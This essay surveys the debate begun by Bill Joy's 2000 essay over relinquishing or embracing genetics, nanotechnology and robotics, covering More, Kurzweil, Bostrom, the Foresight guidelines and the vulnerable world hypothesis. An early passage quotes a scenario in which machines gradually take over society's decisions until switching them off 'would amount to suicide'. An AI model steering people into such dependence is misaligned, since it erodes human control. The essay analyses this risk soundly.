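# Relinquishing or embracing dangerous technology: the debate over how to avoid catastrophe

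## How the dispute began

Relinquishment means deliberately not developing a technology, or not pursuing the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. The opposing view, technological embrace, holds that advancing technology, including defences, is the main remedy for catastrophic risk. People have argued about forbidden knowledge for centuries, but the current debate began in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called for relinquishment in a magazine essay and a group of futurists responded within weeks. They were arguing about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Philosophers joined the debate over the following decade and introduced much of its vocabulary.

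### The background to Joy's essay

The fear of self-copying machines came from Eric Drexler, who was also an enthusiast for them. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described a future nanotechnology that would handle matter on the scale of single atoms. Its main tool would be the assembler, a machine that could build almost any object to atomic precision from a design, raw chemicals and energy. Drexler expected assemblers to provide cheap goods of nearly every kind and remedies for nearly every disease. But an assembler could also build another assembler. If a machine and each of its copies made one new copy every hour, there would be more than sixteen million of them after a day. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length a passage in which Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria", hardier than real ones and able to eat almost anything, could turn the biosphere to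 dust within days. Nanotechnologists nicknamed this the gray goo problem.

Drexler proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, rather than an end to research. In the late 1980s he started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. Joy spoke at the institute's first nanotechnology conference, in 1989, and told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethical questions. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work soon, or ever, and he went back to software.

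Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, and by the late 1990s he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped found. In the autumn of 1998, he was sitting in a hotel bar after a technology conference with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, joined them. Kurzweil said that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, expected them soon. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

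One passage in it troubled Joy more than the rest. It supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and it considers two outcomes. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. The writer expected people to let machines decide more and more because their decisions brought better results, without any rebellion or deliberate handover. Eventually the systems that keep society running would become too complex for any human to manage, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, people keep control, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and everyone else, no longer needed for work, lives at its mercy. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a kind one would keep them comfortable but purposeless, like domestic animals.

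Readers of Kurzweil's book learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer the argument in the passage, and he began showing it to friends without telling them who had written it.

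Joy was also influenced by *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to succeed the human species, and by a conversation in the summer of 1999. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him then that molecular electronics, circuits built from individual molecules, had become practical. Joy had assumed that computer chips would stop improving at the usual rate around 2010. Now he expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030. He went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

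### GNR and dual use

Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, under the label GNR and contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He wrote that engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots could all copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought that individuals or small groups would be able to use these technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities.

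GNR is also clearly dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Nuclear technology is too, but Joy thought that in 1945 its commercial and military uses had been reasonably separable, and that governments could keep the military research inside national laboratories. Companies were developing GNR for sale, and he saw no similar division between the two uses.

In 2000, Bill Joy judged the breakthrough to molecular assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years" and an intelligent robot possible by 2030. No assembler had been built by 2020. He proposed relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

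Joy's essay gives little support for reading him as an opponent of technology in general. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, and he said he was no Luddite. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, provided it was developed with proper care about moving genes between species. His major worry about genetic engineering was that somebody would use it to make a plague, whether by accident, in war or as an act of terror. Readers can still easily mistake him for a general opponent of technology, because the essay also questions the pursuit of endless economic growth and never lists which lines of GNR research should end.

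Warnings about technology were not new in 2000, but Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, wrote in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences* (2001) that the alarm now came from "the leaders of change", naming Drexler and Joy. Kurzweil likewise attributed the attention Joy's warning received to Joy's standing, and compared it to the stir when the currency speculator George Soros criticised the excesses of capitalism.

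### The replies of 2000

An organised answer came from the transhumanists, who hold that people can and should use technology to improve human capacities far beyond their present limits. A being with capacities far beyond those of any present human would be a posthuman. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, separates the view's factual claim, that technology will make such a change possible, from its moral claim, that people ought to hasten it. A person can accept the first and reject the second, as Joy more or less did. He took the merging of humans and machines seriously as a prospect and feared that "our humanity may well be lost" in the process.

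Transhumanism became a distinct school of thought in the 1980s, according to The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, and by the 1990s it had its own publications and organisations. One was the now-defunct Extropy Institute, which grew out of a magazine founded in 1988 and had the philosopher Max More as its president. In the 2002 dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More said his outlook came from dissatisfaction with human limits, in wisdom and emotional development as much as in physical powers. He had given up on religion and on an early interest in psychic phenomena, and concluded that only science and technology, "steered by human values", could take people past those limits.

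More's reply to Joy, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on the institute's website on 7 May, followed by a press release on 18 May. In the release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), More presented Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies in the rebuttal. In the essay, More argued that relinquishment could not work and that it would be wrong even to try. His tone was scornful, but he credited Joy with courage for stating his fears in public and agreed that nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence were dangerous. He considered the danger from genetic engineering insignificant by comparison.

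More attacked Joy's essay without reading it carefully. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted Joy's concerns, but Joy names Searle, not Moravec. More also complained that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's scenario of people gradually merging with their machines. Joy does discuss it, calling it the "second dream of robotics", and rejects it. These errors don't undermine More's main objections, but they make his essay a poor guide to what Joy thought.

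Kurzweil's best-known answer to Joy, *Promise and Peril* (2000), appeared in *Interactive Week* on 23 October. He had been responding to Joy since the spring, since More's essay already draws on his objections. Kurzweil had a reputation as the optimist to Joy's pessimist, but he wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He often defended Joy when other commentators dismissed those technologies as impossible. He thought that routine biotechnology laboratories would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. He also quoted Kaczynski with approval on how hard it is to keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad.

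Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil described the difference as one of "granularity." He would give up particular dangerous designs and practices, while he understood Joy to want to give up whole fields.

### Existential risk, and the later papers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the debate's central term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could recover. Bostrom also mentioned the controversy over Joy's article and thanked Joy for discussions.

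He sorted these risks into four kinds:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, through accident or intent.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to develop into posthumans.
- **Shrieks** are posthuman futures that realise only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are posthuman civilisations that slowly lose the things people value.

Bostrom's examples of the second kind, crunches, include a world government that stops technological progress for good. A complete and permanent relinquishment, the extreme version of what Joy's critics accused him of wanting, would therefore count as an existential disaster even if nobody died. Anyone who thinks that human life near its present level would be a perfectly acceptable future has reason to reject that part of the definition, so the term, though useful, is not quite neutral between the two sides.

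Bostrom's paper also gave an example of dual use. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control had produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work in the open literature. Bostrom listed the possible bangs in rough order of probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. He put accidental gray goo only sixth, since engineers could avoid self-replication altogether or make their machines depend on a chemical not found in nature. Drexler himself soon tried to calm fears of gray goo. A Foresight Institute press release of June 2004, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, called the fear "overactive" and announced a paper on safe manufacturing that he had written with Chris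 Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

In 2009 two writers reversed the argument and defended transhumanism as a way to survive. First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009) reports the claim by Mark Walker, a philosophy professor, that transhumanism is civilisation's best bet for survival, and quotes his hope of making people "smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous". A summary in The New Atlantis is less enthusiastic and probably closer to his argument, presenting transhumanism as the best of several bad options. Philippe Verdoux, writing in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, doubted that history shows progress at all but still judged the transhumanist programme safer than its alternatives.

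### The early estimates of survival

In his essay, Joy quoted two estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Two years later, Bostrom wrote that he thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent.

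These estimates were all personal judgements. Bostrom called his a "subjective opinion", and Verdoux pointed out that such estimates can hardly be anything else, because no existential disaster has happened yet and so there is no frequency to measure. Joy adds in a note that Leslie thought the risk substantially higher if we accept the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". Carter reasoned that we should hesitate to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, as we would be if humanity had a long and populous future. This argument can justify raising an estimate of the risk but can't produce one by itself. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual case.

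The estimates also measure different things. Leslie estimated the chance of extinction, over a period that Verdoux gives as 500 years. Bostrom's figure includes disasters short of extinction, and his paper gives no time limit, although Verdoux reads it as covering the next hundred years. Kurzweil's remark, as Joy reports it, has no time limit either. If the danger were the same in every century, Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries would come to about 7 percent a century, far below the 25 percent that Verdoux sets beside it. Verdoux places these figures after President Kennedy's guess that the odds of nuclear war in 1962 were somewhere between one in three and even, and sees a rising trend. The series cannot show a trend, because it mixes nuclear war with extinction and a few tense weeks with five centuries.

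## What each side proposes

Proposals for relinquishment differ in more than the granularity that Kurzweil stressed, and a critic can easily attack a version that its supposed author never held. Five questions are enough to pin a proposal down:

- What do people give up? They might forgo the knowledge by not doing the research, or do the research and build nothing with it, or build the device and refuse to use it for certain purposes.
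- How much of a field do they give up? It could be all of nanotechnology or a single kind of machine.
- For how long? Some would stop for good. Others want a moratorium, a halt meant to last until a date or until stated conditions are met.
- Who gives it up? One scientist can, and so can one company, one country or the whole world.
- How do they enforce it? They might rely on conscience, professional rules, law, inspection or force.

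The answers depend on one another. A chemist can refuse on her own to work on nerve agents, and nobody needs to inspect her laboratory. But if the aim is to leave nobody able to make them, her refusal achieves little, because every laboratory has to comply and somebody has to check. Knowledge is the hardest thing to give up, because people doing ordinary research can come across it by accident, as the Australian researchers did with mousepox.

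### The degrees of relinquishment

The most sweeping proposal is to give up industrial technology altogether. As Verdoux points out, Kaczynski's 1995 manifesto objects to technology that depends on large organisations and accepts whatever a small community can use without outside help. A village can make and mend a hand loom, for example, but needs factories and suppliers elsewhere to make a refrigerator. Kurzweil was therefore not quite right when he wrote that Kaczynski would have people renounce all technology. The anarcho-primitivists go further than Kaczynski and want to return to the hunting and gathering that people lived by before farming.

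Kaczynski went so far because he thought technologies depend on each other. Advanced medicine needs chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy to pay for the equipment, so a society that wants the medicine has to take the rest. Kurzweil approved of this argument, which is awkward because he wanted to give up only the bad parts. He can hold both views if whole fields depend on each other but individual designs mostly don't. For example, medicine probably doesn't need a nanomachine that copies itself in the wild, even though it needs chemistry.

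Broad relinquishment gives up a whole field of technology but keeps the rest of industrial society. More and Kurzweil both attributed it to Joy. More, in his Extropy Institute essay, took Joy to want an end to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "and all associated fields". Kurzweil objected that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, since engineers in every industry are making things smaller for their own reasons. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, notes that the usual definition by size, anything under 100 nanometres, would include most of chemistry. Anyone drafting a ban would have to choose a narrower definition, such as machines that build to atomic precision, and so would move towards fine-grained relinquishment.

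Some people want to give up a technology for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Verdoux cites the psychologist Chellis Glendinning, whose 1990 neo-Luddite manifesto called for an end to television, partly because it disrupts community life. The manifesto's first principle, however, is that neo-Luddites are not against technology.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama would have societies keep using new technology to change the world but not to change people, a course Walker calls "steady as she goes". On Verdoux's account, Fukuyama argues that people have equal rights because they share a human essence that gives each of them inherent value, so technology that changed this essence would remove the basis for equal rights. Joy similarly worried that people might engineer themselves into separate and unequal species and so undermine democracy.

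Reason, a libertarian magazine, replied to Fukuyama that political equality has never rested on human biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was biologically unaltered, which is a good reason to think that shared biology does not guarantee equality. But Fukuyama claimed that equality could not survive without shared biology, and the history of unaltered people can't settle that.

Fukuyama's proposal also does little to prevent catastrophe. It would not stop a laboratory from engineering a plague, since that does not involve altering humans, and Walker complained that Fukuyama did not address dual use. The proposal is hard to rank as broader or narrower than the others because it forbids a purpose but no field of research. It would stop parents from enhancing their children's genes but would not affect engineered crops or viruses.

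Kurzweil proposed giving up only particular designs or practices, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. More, who wrote *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, also accepted this, as long as it was voluntary and a safer path was available.

### How much Joy wanted to give up

Much of what Joy wrote does not fit the broad reading, that he meant to close the fields entirely. His definition covers only certain kinds of knowledge, and he writes of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies". He adds that verification gets harder as relinquished activities become less distinguishable from legitimate ones, a difficulty inspectors would hardly face if the fields were closed. He also asks the people who work on GNR to take personal responsibility for not making weapons, which assumes that their work will continue. His models were the treaties against biological and chemical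 weapons, which left biology and chemistry open.

More and Kurzweil had some reason to read Joy broadly. He calls the GNR technologies too powerful to defend against in the time available. He comes closest to a criterion for what should end when he says that destructive self-replication should worry people most. But he also says that genetic engineering works by self-replication, because it uses the cell's machinery to copy its designs. A ban on everything that copies itself would therefore rule out even the golden rice he approved of. He needed a test for which kinds of copying are dangerous but didn't supply one.

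Joy also left unclear whether he wanted to restrict knowledge or weapons. A weapons treaty forbids people to make and keep certain things, but it does not stop a biologist from learning how a pathogen works. If Joy wanted that kind of treaty for GNR, his proposal was close to a compulsory version of Kurzweil's. If he literally wanted to limit what people may find out, he was asking for far more than the treaties he admired. The moderate reading, that he wanted binding limits on particular lines of GNR work, fits most of the essay but not all of it.

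More also misreported who was supposed to comply. His Extropy Institute essay says Joy's plan assumes "we could agree, as a species" to hold back from GNR. Joy was writing about agreeing on what humanity wants and where it is going, which he thought would help people see what they should relinquish. His leading example was the United States giving up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. But he also wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, which would work only if most of the world let the inspectors in. More could therefore have made his objection without misquoting Joy.

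The table gives each proposal's answers to the five questions, with the first two in one column.

| Proposal | What people give up | For how long | Who must comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski and the anarcho-primitivists | Technology that needs large organisations; for the primitivists, farming too | For good | Everyone | Revolution |
| Joy, as More read him | All of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics | No end stated | Every person, company and government | State control of science |
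| Joy, on the moderate reading | Particular lines of GNR work | No end stated | Most of the world, though one country could start | Inspection, an ethical code, whistleblowers |
| Fukuyama | The technological alteration of people | For good, since his reason does not expire | Anyone able to alter people | A ban, which Verdoux expects to drive the work underground |
| Kurzweil | Particular dangerous designs | No end stated | Technologists | Professional ethics, backed by regulators and surveillance |

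### Two fine-grained rules

Kurzweil gave two examples of designs he would relinquish, both from nanotechnology. One was machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The rule that engineers should not build them comes from guidelines that Drexler, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and others began drafting for the Foresight Institute at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay.

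The drafters count a machine as a replicator only if it has the tools to build a copy of itself, the instructions for doing so, and a means of reading them. A designer can therefore make a machine safe by leaving out either the tools or the instructions.

The 2004 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines has several layers of protection. Manufacturers should not use replicators at all. A factory can instead make tiny parts with specialised tools and join them into larger and larger parts until it has a full-sized product. A machine taken out of such a factory would not work. If somebody builds a replicator, they should do so in approved and controlled circumstances, and it should need something that nature does not provide, such as a special material or an exotic source of energy. A replicator that escaped would then run out and stop. Engineers call this design a vitamin architecture.

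A replicator might still evolve. One copying error in many millions could produce a machine that no longer needed its vitamin, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug. The drafters therefore ask designers to store the construction plan in a code that any copying error would turn into nonsense. A faulty copy would have no usable plan and could not reproduce.

The guidelines were voluntary. In the 2004 version, engineers and companies rate their own compliance with each point from 0 to 5. Jacobstein hoped the guidelines would become specific enough to form the basis for law, enforced through laboratory certificates, unannounced inspections, insurance requirements and penalties. The institute invited Joy to a session on the guidelines in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which could at most discourage smaller accidents. The suggestion was odd because a note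 in his essay cites David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, and Joy had concluded from it that only government regulation was left.

Merkle's broadcast architecture, Kurzweil's other example, keeps the instructions outside the machine that replicates. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, observe that earlier designs for replicators, from the mathematician John von Neumann's to Drexler's assembler of 1986, carried a complete set of plans on board, as living things do. This isn't logically necessary. In a broadcast design, a single central computer holds the plans and sends simple instructions to many tiny constructors, for example as changes in pressure. Each constructor carries out the instructions as they arrive, storing no plan and having almost none of the machinery for interpreting one. With the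 right series of instructions, the constructors can build more constructors, but they can't build anything if the signal stops.

Part of a living cell works like the broadcast architecture. The nucleus sends out instructions in messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, follow them. But the cell also carries its own DNA, so a microbe that escapes from a laboratory takes its instructions with it. Kurzweil therefore called this architecture impossible in biology, at least until nanotechnology can replace DNA with something that gets its codes from outside.

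Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing without instructions from a central computer. They say this is clearest when the computer is a large machine under direct human control. But the design moves the danger to the computer, since whoever controls it can order as much copying as they like. Kurzweil would put the codes on a secure server that guards against unwanted replication, and Jacobstein would encrypt the instructions.

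Giving up free-living replicators would sacrifice very little. Freitas and Merkle argue that doctors could inject medical nanomachines made in a controlled setting and remove them afterward, and that such machines would be simpler and smaller than ones that also had to copy themselves. Fine-grained relinquishment is most convincing in cases like this, where a safer design works as well or better.

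Design rules are less convincing as protection against people who want to do harm. Someone who wants a replicator to spread will put the instructions on board, and Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated group could do this, though with considerable difficulty. Both examples also concern machines that nobody had built. Kurzweil himself thought the nearest danger was a pathogen from an ordinary biotechnology laboratory. Pathogens already copy themselves in nature, and design rules will not make them depend on a vitamin or a signal.

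### The varieties of embrace

Technological embrace is also several proposals. They differ over which technologies to advance, who should advance them and under what controls.

Neither More nor Kurzweil proposed to speed up everything regardless of the danger. The closest idea is "Perpetual Progress", a principle that Toth-Fejel (2000) quotes in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* among the ideas of the Extropians, More's branch of transhumanism. It means removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on people and "advancing without end". It is incomplete as a policy because it sets no order for developing weapons and the defences against them. Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had once been depressed for months about gray goo, expected humanity to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes", a less pessimistic forecast than Joy's.

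More wanted open societies to go faster and to work on defences as they went. In the Extropy Institute essay, he argues that careful designs and ethical guidelines will reduce accidents among people willing to follow them, but that less cautious or less benevolent developers will not comply. If those developers carry on, everyone else needs the most advanced knowledge to defend against them. He asks for better defences against nanotechnology, quicker ways to decode and disable engineered pathogens, and more thought about limiting a runaway artificial intelligence. Supporters of differential technological development would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, whereas More wanted to speed up both because he thought the defences depended on the dangerous technologies.

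A critical chapter in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008) calls this kind of reasoning "arms race logic" and grants that it is powerful, but objects that it makes technologies people have only imagined look inevitable. This is a fair objection to More. His argument works if dangerous rivals are already at work or soon will be, and he assumes that they are. If they are waiting to see what the open societies do, or depend on copying them, developing the technology faster could create the threat it was meant to counter.

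More had other reasons for going faster. He wanted people to absorb advances in computing into their organisations and their bodies as they arrived, so that intelligent machines would become part of humanity rather than a rival to it. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for anyone who values knowledge and progress, so his opposition to it does not depend on his arguments about safety.

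Kurzweil thought technological advance was inevitable and that a country that stopped would be committing economic suicide. But he wanted greater oversight than More did. Besides fine-grained relinquishment, he called for regulators, defences tailored to each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already scanned telephone calls for particular words, and he expected balancing privacy and protection to be one of the century's hard problems. More mentions oversight only as something societies can manage piecemeal, and he planned a separate essay arguing that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control.

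Walker would alter people first. He argues, in a passage that First Things quotes, that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment but that it is "even more dangerous not to attempt it". Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, credits him with the terms "world-engineer" and "person-engineer". Fukuyama would allow people to transform the world but forbid them to alter themselves. Walker thinks that this combination will probably end in extinction, so he considers the activity Fukuyama would forbid the most necessary.

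### What still divides Joy and Kurzweil

On the moderate reading, Joy and Kurzweil want much the same policy for nanotechnology. Both would continue developing the field but give up machines that could spread uncontrollably in nature. Both want a code of ethics for scientists and engineers, with outside checks, and both accept that people will lose some privacy. Kurzweil reported that they had agreed, publicly and privately, that technology will and should progress. Jacobstein lists both among those who commented on the fifth version of the Foresight guidelines or on the risks it addresses. He also lists a "Max Moore", presumably Max More.

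Kurzweil and Joy still disagreed about defences. Kurzweil expected people to develop defences against each dangerous technology as it emerged, while Joy thought these would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

Joy and Kurzweil also disagreed about when to intervene. Joy believed that knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction. If so, a rule against building the final design comes too late, because anyone who ignores it can already build the design. Kurzweil would forbid the final design but let the research continue, because he thought that closing a field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to terrorists.

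Kurzweil and Joy also wanted different futures. Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with their machines and living almost indefinitely. Joy doubted that this was the best utopia to aim for, even apart from the danger. People accept less risk for an outcome they want less, so the two could have agreed on every probability and still disagreed about what to do.

Their disagreement matters most where no safe design exists, as with an engineered pathogen. Joy's principle would require stopping the research that teaches people how to make one, with inspectors to verify that it had stopped. Kurzweil would let the research continue because biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. He would rely on regulators, surveillance and medical defences to deal with misuse.

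## The argument that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue

Joy arrived at relinquishment by elimination. He described a danger, considered two other ways of dealing with it, rejected both and called relinquishment the "only realistic alternative" he could see. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Their products can copy themselves, so a small release or a single mistake can become a very large one.
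3. Using them takes knowledge and no rare materials or large plants, so individuals and small groups can do it.
4. Neither defensive shields nor escape into space will save humanity.
5. Therefore people should limit their pursuit of the knowledge.

These premises alone do not show that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue, because governments could also control equipment or supervise the people who use it. Joy himself wanted inspectors. The argument also assumes that people can recognise dangerous knowledge before they have it and can then choose not to pursue it.

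Joy gave little attention to settling space. Some people he took seriously had suggested spreading through the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Joy asked who would take responsibility for most of humanity, who would be left behind, and he suspected that the same problems would follow the emigrants. A self-sufficient colony might still keep the species alive after a plague on Earth, so his reply is stronger against settling space to rescue everyone than against doing so to prevent extinction. He also objected that shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats, but whether that is true depends on whether each technology favours attack or defence.

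### Harm that nobody can undo

Joy argued mostly by analogy that the harm could be irreversible. Overuse of antibiotics bred resistant bacteria. The insecticide DDT bred resistance in malarial mosquitoes, and the malaria parasite itself became resistant to several drugs. He concluded that a change to a complex system spreads through it in ways that are hard to predict.

These examples are good evidence that technology causes lasting surprises, but weak evidence that it causes catastrophes. Nobody can recall resistant bacteria, yet doctors still cure most infections. Joy's argument required something both impossible to recall and deadly on a huge scale, and his main candidates were an engineered plague and gray goo.

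It is easy to believe that a designed plague could cause mass death, since the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people and nobody designed it. Causing extinction would be much harder, because a disease would have to reach and kill nearly everyone, including people on remote islands. Joy moves between mass death and extinction without saying which he means. The distinction matters because a person who would accept limits on science to prevent extinction might not accept the same limits to prevent another pandemic like that of 1918.

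### Self-replication and gray goo

Self-replication matters because it lets harm grow without more human effort. Destroying a hundred cities with bombs takes about a hundred bombs. A weapon that copies itself could need to be built only once, since it takes the material and energy for further copies from its surroundings. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where messages can multiply out of control. He wrote that this disables a machine or a network at worst, whereas uncontrolled copying in the newer technologies could damage the physical world.

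The extreme case is gray goo, in which self-copying nanorobots eat the world's living matter. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers to call it "global ecophagy". A bacterium that divided unchecked every twenty minutes would have descendants outweighing the Earth in under two days, but real bacteria run out of food, and other organisms eat them. A nanorobot would also need more than the ability to double. It would have to find usable materials and energy in the wild, and multiply faster than its copies starved or were destroyed. Drexler's warning assumed these abilities. Living things prove that self-copying machinery is possible, but not that an artificial version could outcompete everything alive.

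Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that useful nanotechnology needs no free-living replicators. If they were right, manufacturers and laboratories would have no reason to build one, and gray goo would be much less likely to come from "a simple laboratory accident," as Joy feared. The paper does less to address the fear that someone will build a replicator on purpose.

Joy also worried that self-replication might be more common in nature than people thought and therefore harder to control. His evidence was a 1996 article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a protein fragment, 32 amino acids long, that speeds up its own production. But the fragment worked by joining two ready-made halves that chemists had supplied, and it could not have obtained them outside the test tube.

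Robots fit the argument least well. Joy thought it a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species. However, a robot full of computer chips can't reproduce without chip factories, mines and power stations, the large facilities that GNR supposedly does without. Software copies itself easily, but building more robot bodies for it would still require industry.

Joy's argument is strong for pathogens because they already copy themselves, so nobody has to invent that ability. The danger from pathogens is enough to sustain the argument, but it supports limits on some parts of biology and gives little reason to limit nanotechnology or robotics.

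### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for destruction where knowledge is the only scarce ingredient. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. He pointed out that ideas need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. He also warned that the last step to a dangerous technology might be small and sudden, like the surprise announcement that scientists had cloned a mammal, so people watching for gradual progress would have little warning.

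Joy had in mind someone like the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote.

The remark undermines his own premise. If Kaczynski's choice of subject protected the public, then information alone was not enough, because he could have read molecular biology in a library. He lacked years of laboratory training, which nobody can copy the way they can copy a scientific paper.

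A would-be attacker needs information, materials and skill, and which of these is scarcest depends on the technology. Materials are the main constraint for nuclear weapons but are easier to find for biological ones, so a biological attack depends much more on skill. Joy's premise is true only if skill is also easy to acquire, or if written instructions can replace it.

### How the danger grows with access

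A simple calculation shows why the number of capable people matters so much. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that N people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small probability p of doing so in any year. One person fails to cause a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the N people act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is

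1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table sets p at one in ten million.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The danger rises from one row of the table to the next only because more people can act, not because anyone becomes more malicious. As long as the risk is small, ten times as many people means about ten times the risk.

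The formula assumes that people act independently, which is unlikely. One attack could inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown, and a war could make many people dangerous at the same time. If p is zero in half of all years and two in ten million in the other half, the average p is unchanged, but with ten million capable people the average yearly risk falls from 63 percent to about 43 percent, while the risk in the bad years rises to 86 percent. If an attack takes ten people, N should count teams, and any member of a team can refuse or go to the police.

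The assumption that p is constant is also doubtful. The first 10,000 people with a new ability would probably be specialists with careers to lose and colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. The next ten million might be less careful or less closely watched, which would raise p, or less competent, which would lower it. People who want to cause harm may also seek out the ability, so those who acquire it may not resemble the general public. And p would surely change after a first catastrophe, because the survivors would take drastic steps to prevent another.

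Joy's argument depends most on the assumption that people who have access to the information can use it. N should include only those who can use it, and they may be a small share of those who can read it. If ten million people have the information but only 5 percent can use it, N is 500,000 and the yearly risk is about 5 percent instead of 63 percent, which is still alarming. The risk can also rise without any new discovery if the work gets easier, because more people can then do it.

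### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom developed this argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

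Bostrom illustrated a black ball with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went on to think of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have such weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery.

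Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he would have had trouble persuading colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Once bombs began destroying cities, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, with little hope of finding them all. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

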